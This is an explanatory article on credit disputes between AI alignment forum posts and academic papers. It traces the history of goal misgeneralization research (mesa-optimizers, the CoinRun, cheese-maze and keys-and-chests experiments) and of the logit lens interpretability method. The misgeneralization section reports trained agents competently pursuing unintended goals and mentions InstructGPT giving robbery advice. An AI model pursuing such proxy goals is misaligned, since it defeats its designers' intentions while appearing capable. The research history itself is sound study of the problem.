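# Priority disputes between alignment forum posts and academic papers

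## How forum posts and papers come to claim the same idea

A priority dispute is a disagreement about who was first with an idea, method or finding, and so who deserves the credit. One kind recurs in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Very similar ideas appear in a paper and in a post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two public websites where researchers post without formal peer review. Sometimes the post came first, by months or years, and the paper made the idea famous. In other cases, forum writers were excited about something that linguists, statisticians or machine learning researchers had published long before. Fairly often, the same person wrote both the post and the paper.

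### Two websites and an archive

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 about how people reason badly and how they might do better. The LessWrong team recounts in its FAQ that Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009. The site's official subject is still human reasoning, but Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. According to LessWrong's welcome page, many early members decided years ago that AI was "a very big deal for the future of humanity". Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with more points ("karma") count more.

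The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower site for alignment researchers. In its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who could post without review. Membership has stayed hard to get. In a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that the team was very unlikely to accept almost any application. Non-members can still submit posts under the rules in *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. They get a decision within three days, and the post appears on LessWrong in the meantime. Members' posts also go to LessWrong automatically, so the two sites are close to being one publication for questions of priority.

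The Forum's founders saw it as an improvement on journals. Among its advantages they listed immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which they likened to peer review. Their rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab belonged there. So a post reporting months of experiments, with code attached, is dated the same way as an afternoon's speculation.

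Researchers usually first release a paper as a preprint on arXiv, a free online archive. Volunteer moderators there check that it looks like research and is in the right category, but they don't referee it. The researchers may then submit it to a journal or, more often in machine learning, a conference, where reviewers recommend acceptance or rejection. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) ranks the ways of sharing work by increasing effort and readership: private Google documents passed among a few trusted people, then forum posts, then arXiv, then conferences. It also says that traditional academics seldom treat a blog post as research, however good it is.

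Moving a forum post to arXiv can be harder than it looks. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, tried to submit a post he had written with Tom Lieberum on "grokking", in which a small network abruptly stops memorising its training examples and starts to generalise. The moderators rejected a plain PDF and then a properly typeset version, without giving a reason. Other researchers thought the content was clearly suitable, and a conference accepted a paper on the work the following year.

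arXiv has since become stricter. Singh (2025) noted that from October 31, 2025, its computer science section would post review articles and position papers only with proof that a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. This rule excludes much of the conceptual writing typical of the forums. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions reached 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv now limits each author to two new papers a month. The LessWrong team likewise announced that its software would reject posts that scored too high on a test for AI-written text.

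### Why interpretability stayed on the forums until 2023

Many of the disputed ideas come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes from its internal parts. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term and its community, says that until mid-2023 most of the community's work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely on arXiv or in academic venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe give no count, and they write from the older academic tradition of studying language models, but people on the forums described their own habits in much the same way.

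David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, had been urging forum researchers to write papers. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses several of these conversations into a short dialogue, in which the researchers reply that papers are a lot of work, that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write for machine learning venues, and that nobody has the time. Krueger added a more cynical explanation: staying unpublished builds a "moat", because newcomers have to talk to you and more skilled competitors stay away. Several commenters rejected this, one because anybody can follow a link to a forum post. Others defended the forums as the better system. Someone who had moved over from neuroscience called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Another commenter warned that researchers who publish only on LessWrong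 risk having their ideas stolen and will certainly collect fewer citations.

Some people also feared that understanding networks better would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Saphra and Wiegreffe slightly overstate the case when they cite Hobbhahn and Chan as an example of advocacy against publication. Hobbhahn and Chan held that there was no general answer to whether to publish. They recommended showing risky findings first to a small trusted circle and publishing the rest widely, and they knew of only two papers on improving AI capabilities that had taken a core motivation from interpretability research. They also printed the opinion of Nanda, who was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* one reader suspected that the field published too many blog posts and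 too few conference papers. Fear of advancing capabilities probably kept some work private, but the reasons Krueger heard (effort, habit, an audience already at hand) better explain why people posted work on a forum without also writing a paper.

Academics and forum researchers were often unaware of each other's work. Many academics who studied language models did not know that a second community was growing on the forums, and popular guides for that community often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Academics soon complained that forum researchers were rediscovering their work. The two groups have since mixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), for instance, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit Apollo Research, as well as academics from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

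### What a person can be first to do

People who argue over priority are often talking about different achievements. For example, a researcher might look at many inputs and notice that one neuron, a small unit inside a neural network, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A second person calls such a neuron "polysemantic". A third proposes an explanation, perhaps that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so each neuron represents several. A fourth sketches a second network that could be trained to separate the mixed signals, but reports no systematic test. A fifth trains that network on a small model and shows that the separated signals make sense. A sixth shows that the method still works on a large model that people use, where it may cost much more and fail in new ways.

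All six can truthfully say they were first. People disagree about how much credit a sketch deserves relative to a demonstration, and the question comes up constantly because forums are full of sketches, while conference reviewers mostly want demonstrations.

Names are especially misleading as evidence of priority. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. But Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of the insides of language models back to 2016, many of them with goals and methods that a mechanistic researcher would recognise. Olah wanted to distinguish this kind of analysis from "saliency" methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The approach was new in computer vision, but not in language, where the community later applied it. A claim to be first should therefore specify the field as well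 as the achievement.

### Four relations between an earlier and a later text

Often the later authors learned the idea from the earlier text and cited it, so there is little to dispute. The other cases fall under four headings.

Rediscovery means arriving at an already published idea without having learned it from the earlier source. In near-simultaneous independent work, two groups have the idea at about the same time, and the second is already well into its project when the first publishes. In development by the same people, a post's author later turns it into a paper, alone or with new colleagues, so calling the paper a rediscovery is a mistake. Uncredited borrowing means using an idea learned from an earlier source without citing that source. Of the four, only uncredited borrowing implies that someone is at fault, though carelessness can cause it as easily as dishonesty.

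arXiv stamps each submission with the time the author sent it in and keeps every public version permanently. On the help page *Submission Version Availability*, its staff call this record "a useful aid to peer review and verification of intellectual priority". If the first version of a paper doesn't cite a post and the second does, the authors probably learned of the post, or were persuaded that it mattered, between the two. Forum posts are weaker evidence, because authors can edit them. When LessWrong introduced its revision history, an ordinary edit left no visible entry there unless the author chose to record one. Some of the text in an old post may therefore be newer than the date at the top, and dated comments that quote the original can be better evidence than the post itself.

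Publication dates don't establish what anyone knew. A paper that comes out three weeks after a post was almost certainly begun before it, which suggests independence, but the idea may have circulated for months in private documents, the lowest rung of Hobbhahn and Chan's ladder, before either text was public. A citation proves that the authors knew of the earlier work by the time they finished writing, but not that they got the idea from it, since people also find precedents while drafting the "related work" section. A missing citation proves even less, because many researchers in the field never saw the forums and others didn't think a blog post counted as work to cite.

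Acknowledgements help by showing who talked to whom. Authors' own statements are usually the only direct evidence of what they had read. Because authors have a stake in the dispute, these statements are most trustworthy when they go against the author's interest, as when a researcher concedes that a rival got there first. A charge of borrowing needs evidence, such as a distinctive term or example that appears in both texts, or a comment showing that the later author read the earlier post. Without such evidence, it is safer to describe the later work as a rediscovery.

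### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of the disputed methods are ways to examine the internals of transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 numbers.

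These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up information from the noun several words back. A feed-forward network, whose units are the neurons mentioned above, then works on each position separately. Researchers call all the numbers the network computes along the way its activations, in contrast to its weights, which are set by training and stay the same for every input.

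A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. If x₀ is the vector at some position before the first layer and u₁, u₂ and so on are the updates from successive layers, the vector after the last of L layers is

x_L = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L.

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and its length is the same at every layer, so a researcher can inspect it or add something to it at any depth.

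At the top, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the vector, entry by entry, and summing gives that token's score, or logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction for the next token.

### Three features in two dimensions

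A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a space of 768 dimensions would hold 768 features and no more. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap. Two neurons are enough to show how. Draw their activations as the two axes of a plane, and place three features at 120 degrees to one another:

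- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If we treat negative readings as zero, as many networks do with their neurons, the result is exactly right, with A on and B and C off.

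Now let A and B occur together. The activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. These still show which two features are present, but at half their true strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The method is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. That is a reasonable guess about language, since a sentence in French is unlikely to also be about baseball and full of legal citations. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions than neurons, each overlapping only slightly with most of the others.

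The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The first neuron has a value of 1 when A is present and −0.5 when either B or C is present, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Neither neuron represents a single feature, so someone who studied them one at a time would find them confusing, even though the network stores the three features as clean directions.

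## Goal misgeneralization and its forum antecedents, 2016–2022

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. For example, a program that has learned to play a video game may still jump every pit and dodge every enemy on an unfamiliar level, but head to the wrong place. This differs from a loss of ability, where the program can stop functioning and get stuck in a corner.

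Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers stated the goal well. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions and a training procedure strengthens the behavior that earned reward. If two goals would have earned the same reward throughout training, the agent can't learn from that training which one the designers meant.

People discussed goal misgeneralization on forums for years before anyone tested it. The record of who contributed what is unusually good, mostly because the people who ran the experiments cited the posts that had suggested them.

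### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The worry began with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive fitness, but it produced humans, whose own goals no longer reliably track fitness. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* uses the term for any optimizer that results from heavy optimization pressure on a different system. The fear was that training a powerful AI might create such a daemon inside it.

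Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article on daemons on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing, probably in 2016. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Wei Dai had already described a similar idea in a message to a mailing list in December 2003. The wiki also lists two posts on daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote in February 2017 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned the analogy into a set of terms for machine learning. It appeared in June 2019 both as a preprint and on the Alignment Forum, so there is no priority dispute between the two versions.

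Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that training is already a search. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score on some measure, the base objective. The network it finds may also conduct a search. For example, a chess network might consider possible moves and choose the best by some internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its internal standard the mesa-objective.

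Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one of the paper's main purposes was to separate the loss function used in training from the objective that the model learns to follow internally. The two can differ because training scores only behaviour, so a mesa-objective that produces good behaviour on every training example scores well even if it would produce bad behaviour on other inputs.

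### The experiments sketched in September 2019

At that point no experiment supported the argument. By early September 2019 Hubinger had posted *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which he described as mostly "a brain dump". It came out of research at OpenAI under Paul Christiano's guidance. One proposal was to let an agent see its own reward, then falsify that reward during testing to find out whether the agent followed the false signal. Another, "objective unidentifiability", is close to what researchers eventually did. The idea was to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives would lead to different behavior, looking for a proxy that it pursued competently while scoring badly on the true reward.

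Hubinger told readers that they didn't need permission to take on any of the work he had sketched, but added in a footnote, "please do say that you got the idea from here".

On September 23 Hubinger posted a fuller plan for a single experiment. The experimenter trains an agent to reach the end of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end, then tests it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If the agent wanders aimlessly, it has lost its abilities, and if it reaches the end, it has learned the intended goal. The worrying outcome is that it navigates expertly to the arrow, because it has then kept its abilities but learned the wrong goal. Hubinger thought current networks could probably show this behavior, but expected that the network would have to be doing some kind of internal search.

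Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had recently drafted a similar proposal, which Hubinger acknowledged in the post. Shah disagreed about the search, commenting that learned habits that look nothing like search might also carry over well to new situations, and that an observer could still describe the agent as having a goal. Shah also guessed that the easiest failure to produce would involve a means to an end. An agent that has to do X to do Y may come to value both, and may do only X when X later becomes easy.

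A few days after Hubinger's suggestion, Matthew Barnett posted a design for that experiment. It used a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it walks over, and any key opens any chest, after which both disappear. Only opening chests earns reward. During training, keys are scarce and chests are common, so an agent that only seeks keys will do well because it will run into chests along the way. In the test, the proportions are reversed. Barnett predicted that the agent would keep hoarding keys, much as people still crave calories now that food is plentiful. He proposed comparing the agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally.

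Barnett's stated aim was to create a mesa-optimizer. Readers liked the environment but questioned this aim. One doubted that hoarding keys would prove that the network was performing a search internally. Another asked why the search mattered, since the danger came from abilities that carry over to new situations when the goal does not.

### A coin, some cheese and too many keys

Nearly two years later, a group that had met through AI Safety Camp, which assembles teams for research projects, ran the experiments. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games whose levels are generated by a program so that an agent can't succeed by memorising them. Unless they say otherwise, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

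In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues then put the coin in random places on levels the agent had never seen. The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into it by accident, but often missed it and carried on competently to the end of the level.

The forum write-up *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) also tested how often the coin has to move during training before the agent learns to pursue it. Further agents were trained with the coin placed randomly 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the time. The more often it moved, the less often the trained agent ran past it. In a comment on the write-up, adamShimi read the graph as showing that moving the coin just 2 percent of the time cut these failures to a third, and noted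 that agents trained with more variety died or got stuck more often.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied the distance instead of the frequency. They found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. They also made the coin invisible to an agent trained in the ordinary way, and its reward barely changed, so it had evidently been collecting coins by bumping into them.

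Even "get to the end of the level" only approximately describes what the agent had learned. The training method produces an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. For the 2022 conference version, the team compared the critic's estimates across 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. So the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

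The first maze experiment adapted Hubinger's plan, in which an agent trained to reach a place might chase a marker instead. The experiment swapped these roles by training an agent to reach a marker, a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the team trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went for the star except when it got stuck.

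Barnett's environment worked roughly as predicted. The agent trained with twice as many chests as keys and was tested with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it turned to the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick those up. "Collect as many keys as possible" is one interpretation of this behavior, but as adamShimi suggested, "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" might fit as well.

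The conference version addresses this difficulty with a formal test proposed by David Krueger, an academic who joined the project partway through and later urged forum researchers to write papers. The test compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for a particular square, or that it is a "device" following a fixed table from observations to actions. The team tried this on artificially generated paths in a small grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a memorised route that failed when the starting square changed. The team concedes that the method becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers still have to judge behaviour in the games themselves by watching it.

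### Whom the experimenters credited

Koch and colleagues describe the cheese maze as an implementation of "an idea from Hubinger" and the keys-and-chests environment as "first suggested by Barnett". Their bibliography lists both posts, but not the earlier brain dump with the footnote about credit. The conference version misdates Hubinger's September 2019 post to 2020. According to the statement of contributions, Lee Sharkey conceived the CoinRun experiment, and Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating this type of failure.

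The conference version also traces public discussion of the idea outside academia back to at least 2016, citing Yudkowsky's Arbital article and a post by Christiano from that year. It describes Hubinger and colleagues and a 2019 Alignment Forum post by Vladimir Mikulik, one of their co-authors, as "perhaps the first" to distinguish explicitly between losing an ability and losing the goal.

One group sketched the experiments in public and a largely different group carried them out, with advice from Hubinger and Shah, who are thanked first in the acknowledgements, so the later work was not a rediscovery. Koch and colleagues claimed the first explicit empirical demonstration, and forum users agreed. Shah commented under the post by jbkjr and Langosco that it was good to see the experiments "finally" run. In the post, jbkjr and Langosco concede that the problem might already seem obvious to many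 people on the forum, and say that their purpose is to convince machine learning researchers elsewhere.

### Why the name changed

By 2020 people were using "inner alignment failure" for two things. Hubinger's 2019 plan had used it for any case in which abilities generalise and the objective doesn't. The original definition covered only mesa-optimizers, which are networks that run an internal search. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) kept the narrow meaning and renamed the broad one objective robustness. Under these definitions inner alignment is one part of objective robustness, and a network that does no internal search can fail at objective robustness without failing at inner alignment. One reader complained that the definitions needed mathematical notation and, at the least, a very simple worked model.

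The researchers who ran the coin experiment adopted the term "objective robustness" for their 2021 preprint. In a separate forum post on terminology, they explained that many readers would take "inner misalignment" as a claim to have found a mesa-optimizer, and the experiments hadn't shown one.

The same post described a deeper disagreement. Some researchers wanted to define the problem by the objective inside the model. Others, especially Shah, preferred to talk only about how the model behaves outside its training conditions. The first approach has a problem if we can only infer the objective from behaviour. If we watch a model in every possible situation and define its objective as whatever it brings about, the model is always competent by definition, and no failure can count as a loss of ability. Shah's approach avoids this problem but leaves the boundary between losing an ability and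 losing the goal unclear. The team accepted this and wrote that it wasn't fully satisfied with its own term either.

Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization". The 2022 conference version adopted it, with the stated aims of avoiding confusion with reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing, and of not having two terms for one phenomenon. A shorter version by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey is still on the conference's website under the old title, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

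The conference paper, now called *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites the paper by Shah's group as "forthcoming". That paper came out in October 2022 and cites the conference paper as already published. Anyone who settled priority by date alone would therefore credit Langosco and Koch with a name they took from Shah, as they acknowledged.

### A definition for any learning system

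Shah and colleagues extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. Training picks one function from a large family by scoring it on training data. Misgeneralization is possible whenever two functions in the family both score well on that data but behave differently in some test situation. It is *goal* misgeneralization if the model is able to achieve the intended goal in the test situation but its behaviour there fits a different goal. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as having an ability if a little extra training or a better prompt would bring it out. The earlier definition didn't require the model to be able to achieve the intended goal, so it could also count an agent that had lost that ability.

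Their simplest example doesn't need a neural network. An assistant scores flights by adding up weights for cost, stops and night travel, and it looks for weights that explain Alice's past bookings. Alice dislikes stops most, then night flights, then expense, and her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). She once chose a direct night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her true weights explain this choice, since they score the three flights −10, −12 and −13. But the weights (1, −5, 2), which belong to somebody who *likes* expensive night flights, explain it too, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. Suppose the assistant learns these weights and then has to choose between two direct flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 8. The day flight is better by Alice's true weights (−4 against −11), but the learned weights score it 4 and the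 night flight 10, so the assistant competently books the flight she would like less.

The new experiments cover quite different ground:

- In a grid world, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always about, and tested it for 200. Once the monsters were gone it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't.
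- They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic dialogues in which the model has to ask the user for exactly two unknown values. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked anyway, with questions like "What's 6?"
- An agent in a 3D world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the worst order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see its own penalties mounting.

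Another grid-world agent, rewarded for chopping trees, usually wiped out the forest before it learned to limit its chopping. The group also listed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, as a possible case because it gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. The case was uncertain because OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the model may have learned exactly what the raters rewarded.

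"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to fail and so provide little evidence of how often the problem arises by itself. The sphere-following agent is better evidence because other researchers had built it for another purpose.

*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah et al., 2022) cites the earlier experiments of Langosco, Koch and their co-authors, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, whose mesa-optimization it treats as one type of goal misgeneralization. It does not cite Barnett's post, Hubinger's 2019 sketches or the Arbital article. It does cite two Alignment Forum posts on other subjects, so the omissions did not come from a rule against citing forums. A reader could find Hubinger's sketches through the Langosco and Koch paper, which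 had used them directly.

### Was it already known?

An obvious objection is that machine learning researchers had understood goal misgeneralization for years under other names. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system trained on and the data it later meets. Shortcut learning is reliance on a cue that happened to work in training. A problem is underspecified when several solutions fit the training data equally well. All three concepts apply to the CoinRun agent.

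Koch and colleagues don't deny it. In the conference version, they cite the literature on all three and state that CoinRun and the mazes are underspecified. Hubinger anticipated the objection in 2019, warning that if an experimenter arranges for two rewards to be identical throughout training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent learns the wrong one.

The objection gets stronger with the broader definition. Shah and colleagues themselves include old image classifiers among their examples. One, from 2016, was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. Its makers had deliberately chosen wolf pictures that all had snow in them, and it learned to detect snow. Another, meant to identify malignant skin lesions, was influenced by the rulers in the photographs. If "detect snow" counts as a goal, somebody had demonstrated goal misgeneralization five years before the coin experiment. The claim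 to be first holds only if we restrict it to reinforcement learning and to people who set out to separate the two kinds of failure. Koch and colleagues did call theirs the first *explicit* demonstration, and their claim depends heavily on that qualifier.

Even so, the newer term makes a distinction that the older terms don't, between an agent that breaks down and one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The second kind of agent can do much worse than the first, as the sphere-following agent did, and the gap should widen as agents become more capable. A snow detector that mistakes a husky for a wolf, by contrast, is simply wrong. The key and shield examples are also harder to explain away than the coin example, because training contained evidence against the wrong goal. Keys and shields never earned any reward, yet the agents overvalued them.

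The narrower category has also been of some use in theoretical work. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* starts from the usual practice of training an agent for the best average reward over many levels. Such an agent can come close to the best average while failing on the rare levels where the proxy and the real goal differ. The paper instead considers minimising the agent's worst expected regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. It proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under approximate optimization of the average but not of worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal solution.

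The general phenomenon was already known, as stated in both 2022 papers. Forum writers' contribution was to insist on asking whether a failing system is still competent. In a 2018 academic paper, Jan Leike and colleagues had already named a related idea, the "reward-result gap", which is the difference between what designers train a model to do and what it appears to be doing. Koch and colleagues cite that paper.

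### Who gets the credit now

Later papers mostly credit the two 2022 papers, but divide the credit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) takes its definition from Langosco and co-authors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites Shah's group for the term and Hubinger's for "outer alignment", and repeats the coin example. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Langosco and co-authors with the demonstration and Shah's group with "companion demonstrations", and presents mesa-optimization as a separate route to a wrong goal. Barnett's post and the Arbital article are one citation further back, in the bibliography of the conference paper.

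## The logit lens, from a 2020 post to a standard method

The logit lens is a way to read a language model's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers. A pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, and researchers were still citing that post directly in November 2026. By contrast, most readers now find Barnett's keys and chests through another paper's bibliography.

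### A prediction from halfway up the network

A transformer normally applies its last steps (normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U and the softmax) only to the final residual stream vector. But the vector has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can run these steps early. If x_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, the logit lens is

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(x_ℓ)).

Norm is the model's final normalisation. In GPT-2, it subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned adjustments. Since the final vector is x_ℓ plus the updates from all later layers, using the lens amounts to setting those updates to zero.

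Here is an example with invented numbers, ignoring the learned adjustments. The text so far is "The cat lay on the", the vocabulary has three tokens, and each vector has three entries. The rows of the unembedding matrix are:

- floor: (1, 0, 1)
- mat: (0, 1, 1)
- moon: (0, 0, −1)

After a middle layer the vector is (5, 1, 3). Its average is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.63, so it normalises to (1.22, −1.22, 0). The scores are then 1.22 for "floor", −1.22 for "mat" and 0 for "moon", which convert to probabilities of about 72, 6 and 21 percent. The remaining layers add (−4, 4, 3), which makes the final vector (1, 5, 6). The same steps give "floor" 12 percent, "mat" 80 and "moon" 8. According to the lens, "floor" was the most likely word in the middle of the network and "mat" was the most likely at the end.

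Even when the logit lens ranks "floor" first, the model may not have used the idea of a floor for anything. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, as it read the abstract of the paper on GPT-3. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Further up came words of roughly the right kind, which later layers refined into the final prediction. After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million" and then settled on a comma, though the abstract has "billion". By the middle layers the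 model's eventual choice was usually already high in the ranking.

The input seemed to vanish after GPT-2's first layer. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change from early layers that resembled the input to late layers that resembled the output. Yet GPT-2 could still copy a rare word. Given a text that used "plasma" twice in the same phrase, it correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

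Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, helped correct this picture. They suggested measuring each layer's distance from the input as well as from the output, because the post's measure gives different answers in the two directions. nostalgebraist did so and added a section marked as an edit. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller, and some tokens, such as "plasma", remained fairly visible in later layers.

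In the post, nostalgebraist also discussed why the method works. A network could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate them. The first is that each layer adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the same coordinates is easiest to learn. The second is that the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't guarantee that the lens will work, and it later failed on models with much the same design.

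### Precedents: early exits and BERT

Engineers already had a practical reason to take predictions from intermediate layers: it could save computation. In early exiting, a model stops computing once an intermediate prediction seems good enough, on the idea that easy inputs need fewer layers than hard ones. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, list several such systems from 2020 and note that they often use a small extra network to decide when to stop.

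Early exiting and the logit lens both depend on the model having a usable answer before its last layer, but the logit lens requires no training. According to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, other early-exit procedures require changes to the training process, so a researcher can't use them to study a finished model. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio published a method that worked on intermediate layers of image classifiers, but it trained a new output layer for each one. Engineers also want early answers that are right, while an early answer like "oreceptor" is interesting to an interpretability researcher because it is wrong.

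A closer precedent dates from January 2020. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the trained output layer of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, to every intermediate layer with no further training. In most of the models they tried, they recovered more than 80 percent of the input tokens from almost every layer. They concluded that the layers must be fairly similar, so they duplicated some of them, retrained the deeper model on specific tasks and gained about one point on a question-answering benchmark.

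Someone eventually pointed this out in the comments under *interpreting GPT*, writing that the BERT paper "invents essentially the same technique" and asking people to cite it too. The commenter was right about the operation, though nostalgebraist reported not having seen the observation elsewhere, so the available evidence suggests that nostalgebraist rediscovered it. The observation was new, and in one respect the opposite of the earlier one. Kao and colleagues got the input back because BERT learns to output the word at the position it is reading, whereas nostalgebraist saw a prediction taking shape because GPT-2 learns to output the next word.

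### The same readout in academic papers

Four months after the post, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used the same readout in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Their paper is mostly about the feed-forward networks inside each layer, but to study how the layers' outputs combine, they multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the output matrix and checked whether the top token matched the model's final choice. In roughly a third of cases, it already matched in the bottom few layers. They don't cite the post, though their reference list includes work from 2021. Nothing suggests that they had read it, and the four-month gap fits near-simultaneous independent work better than borrowing.

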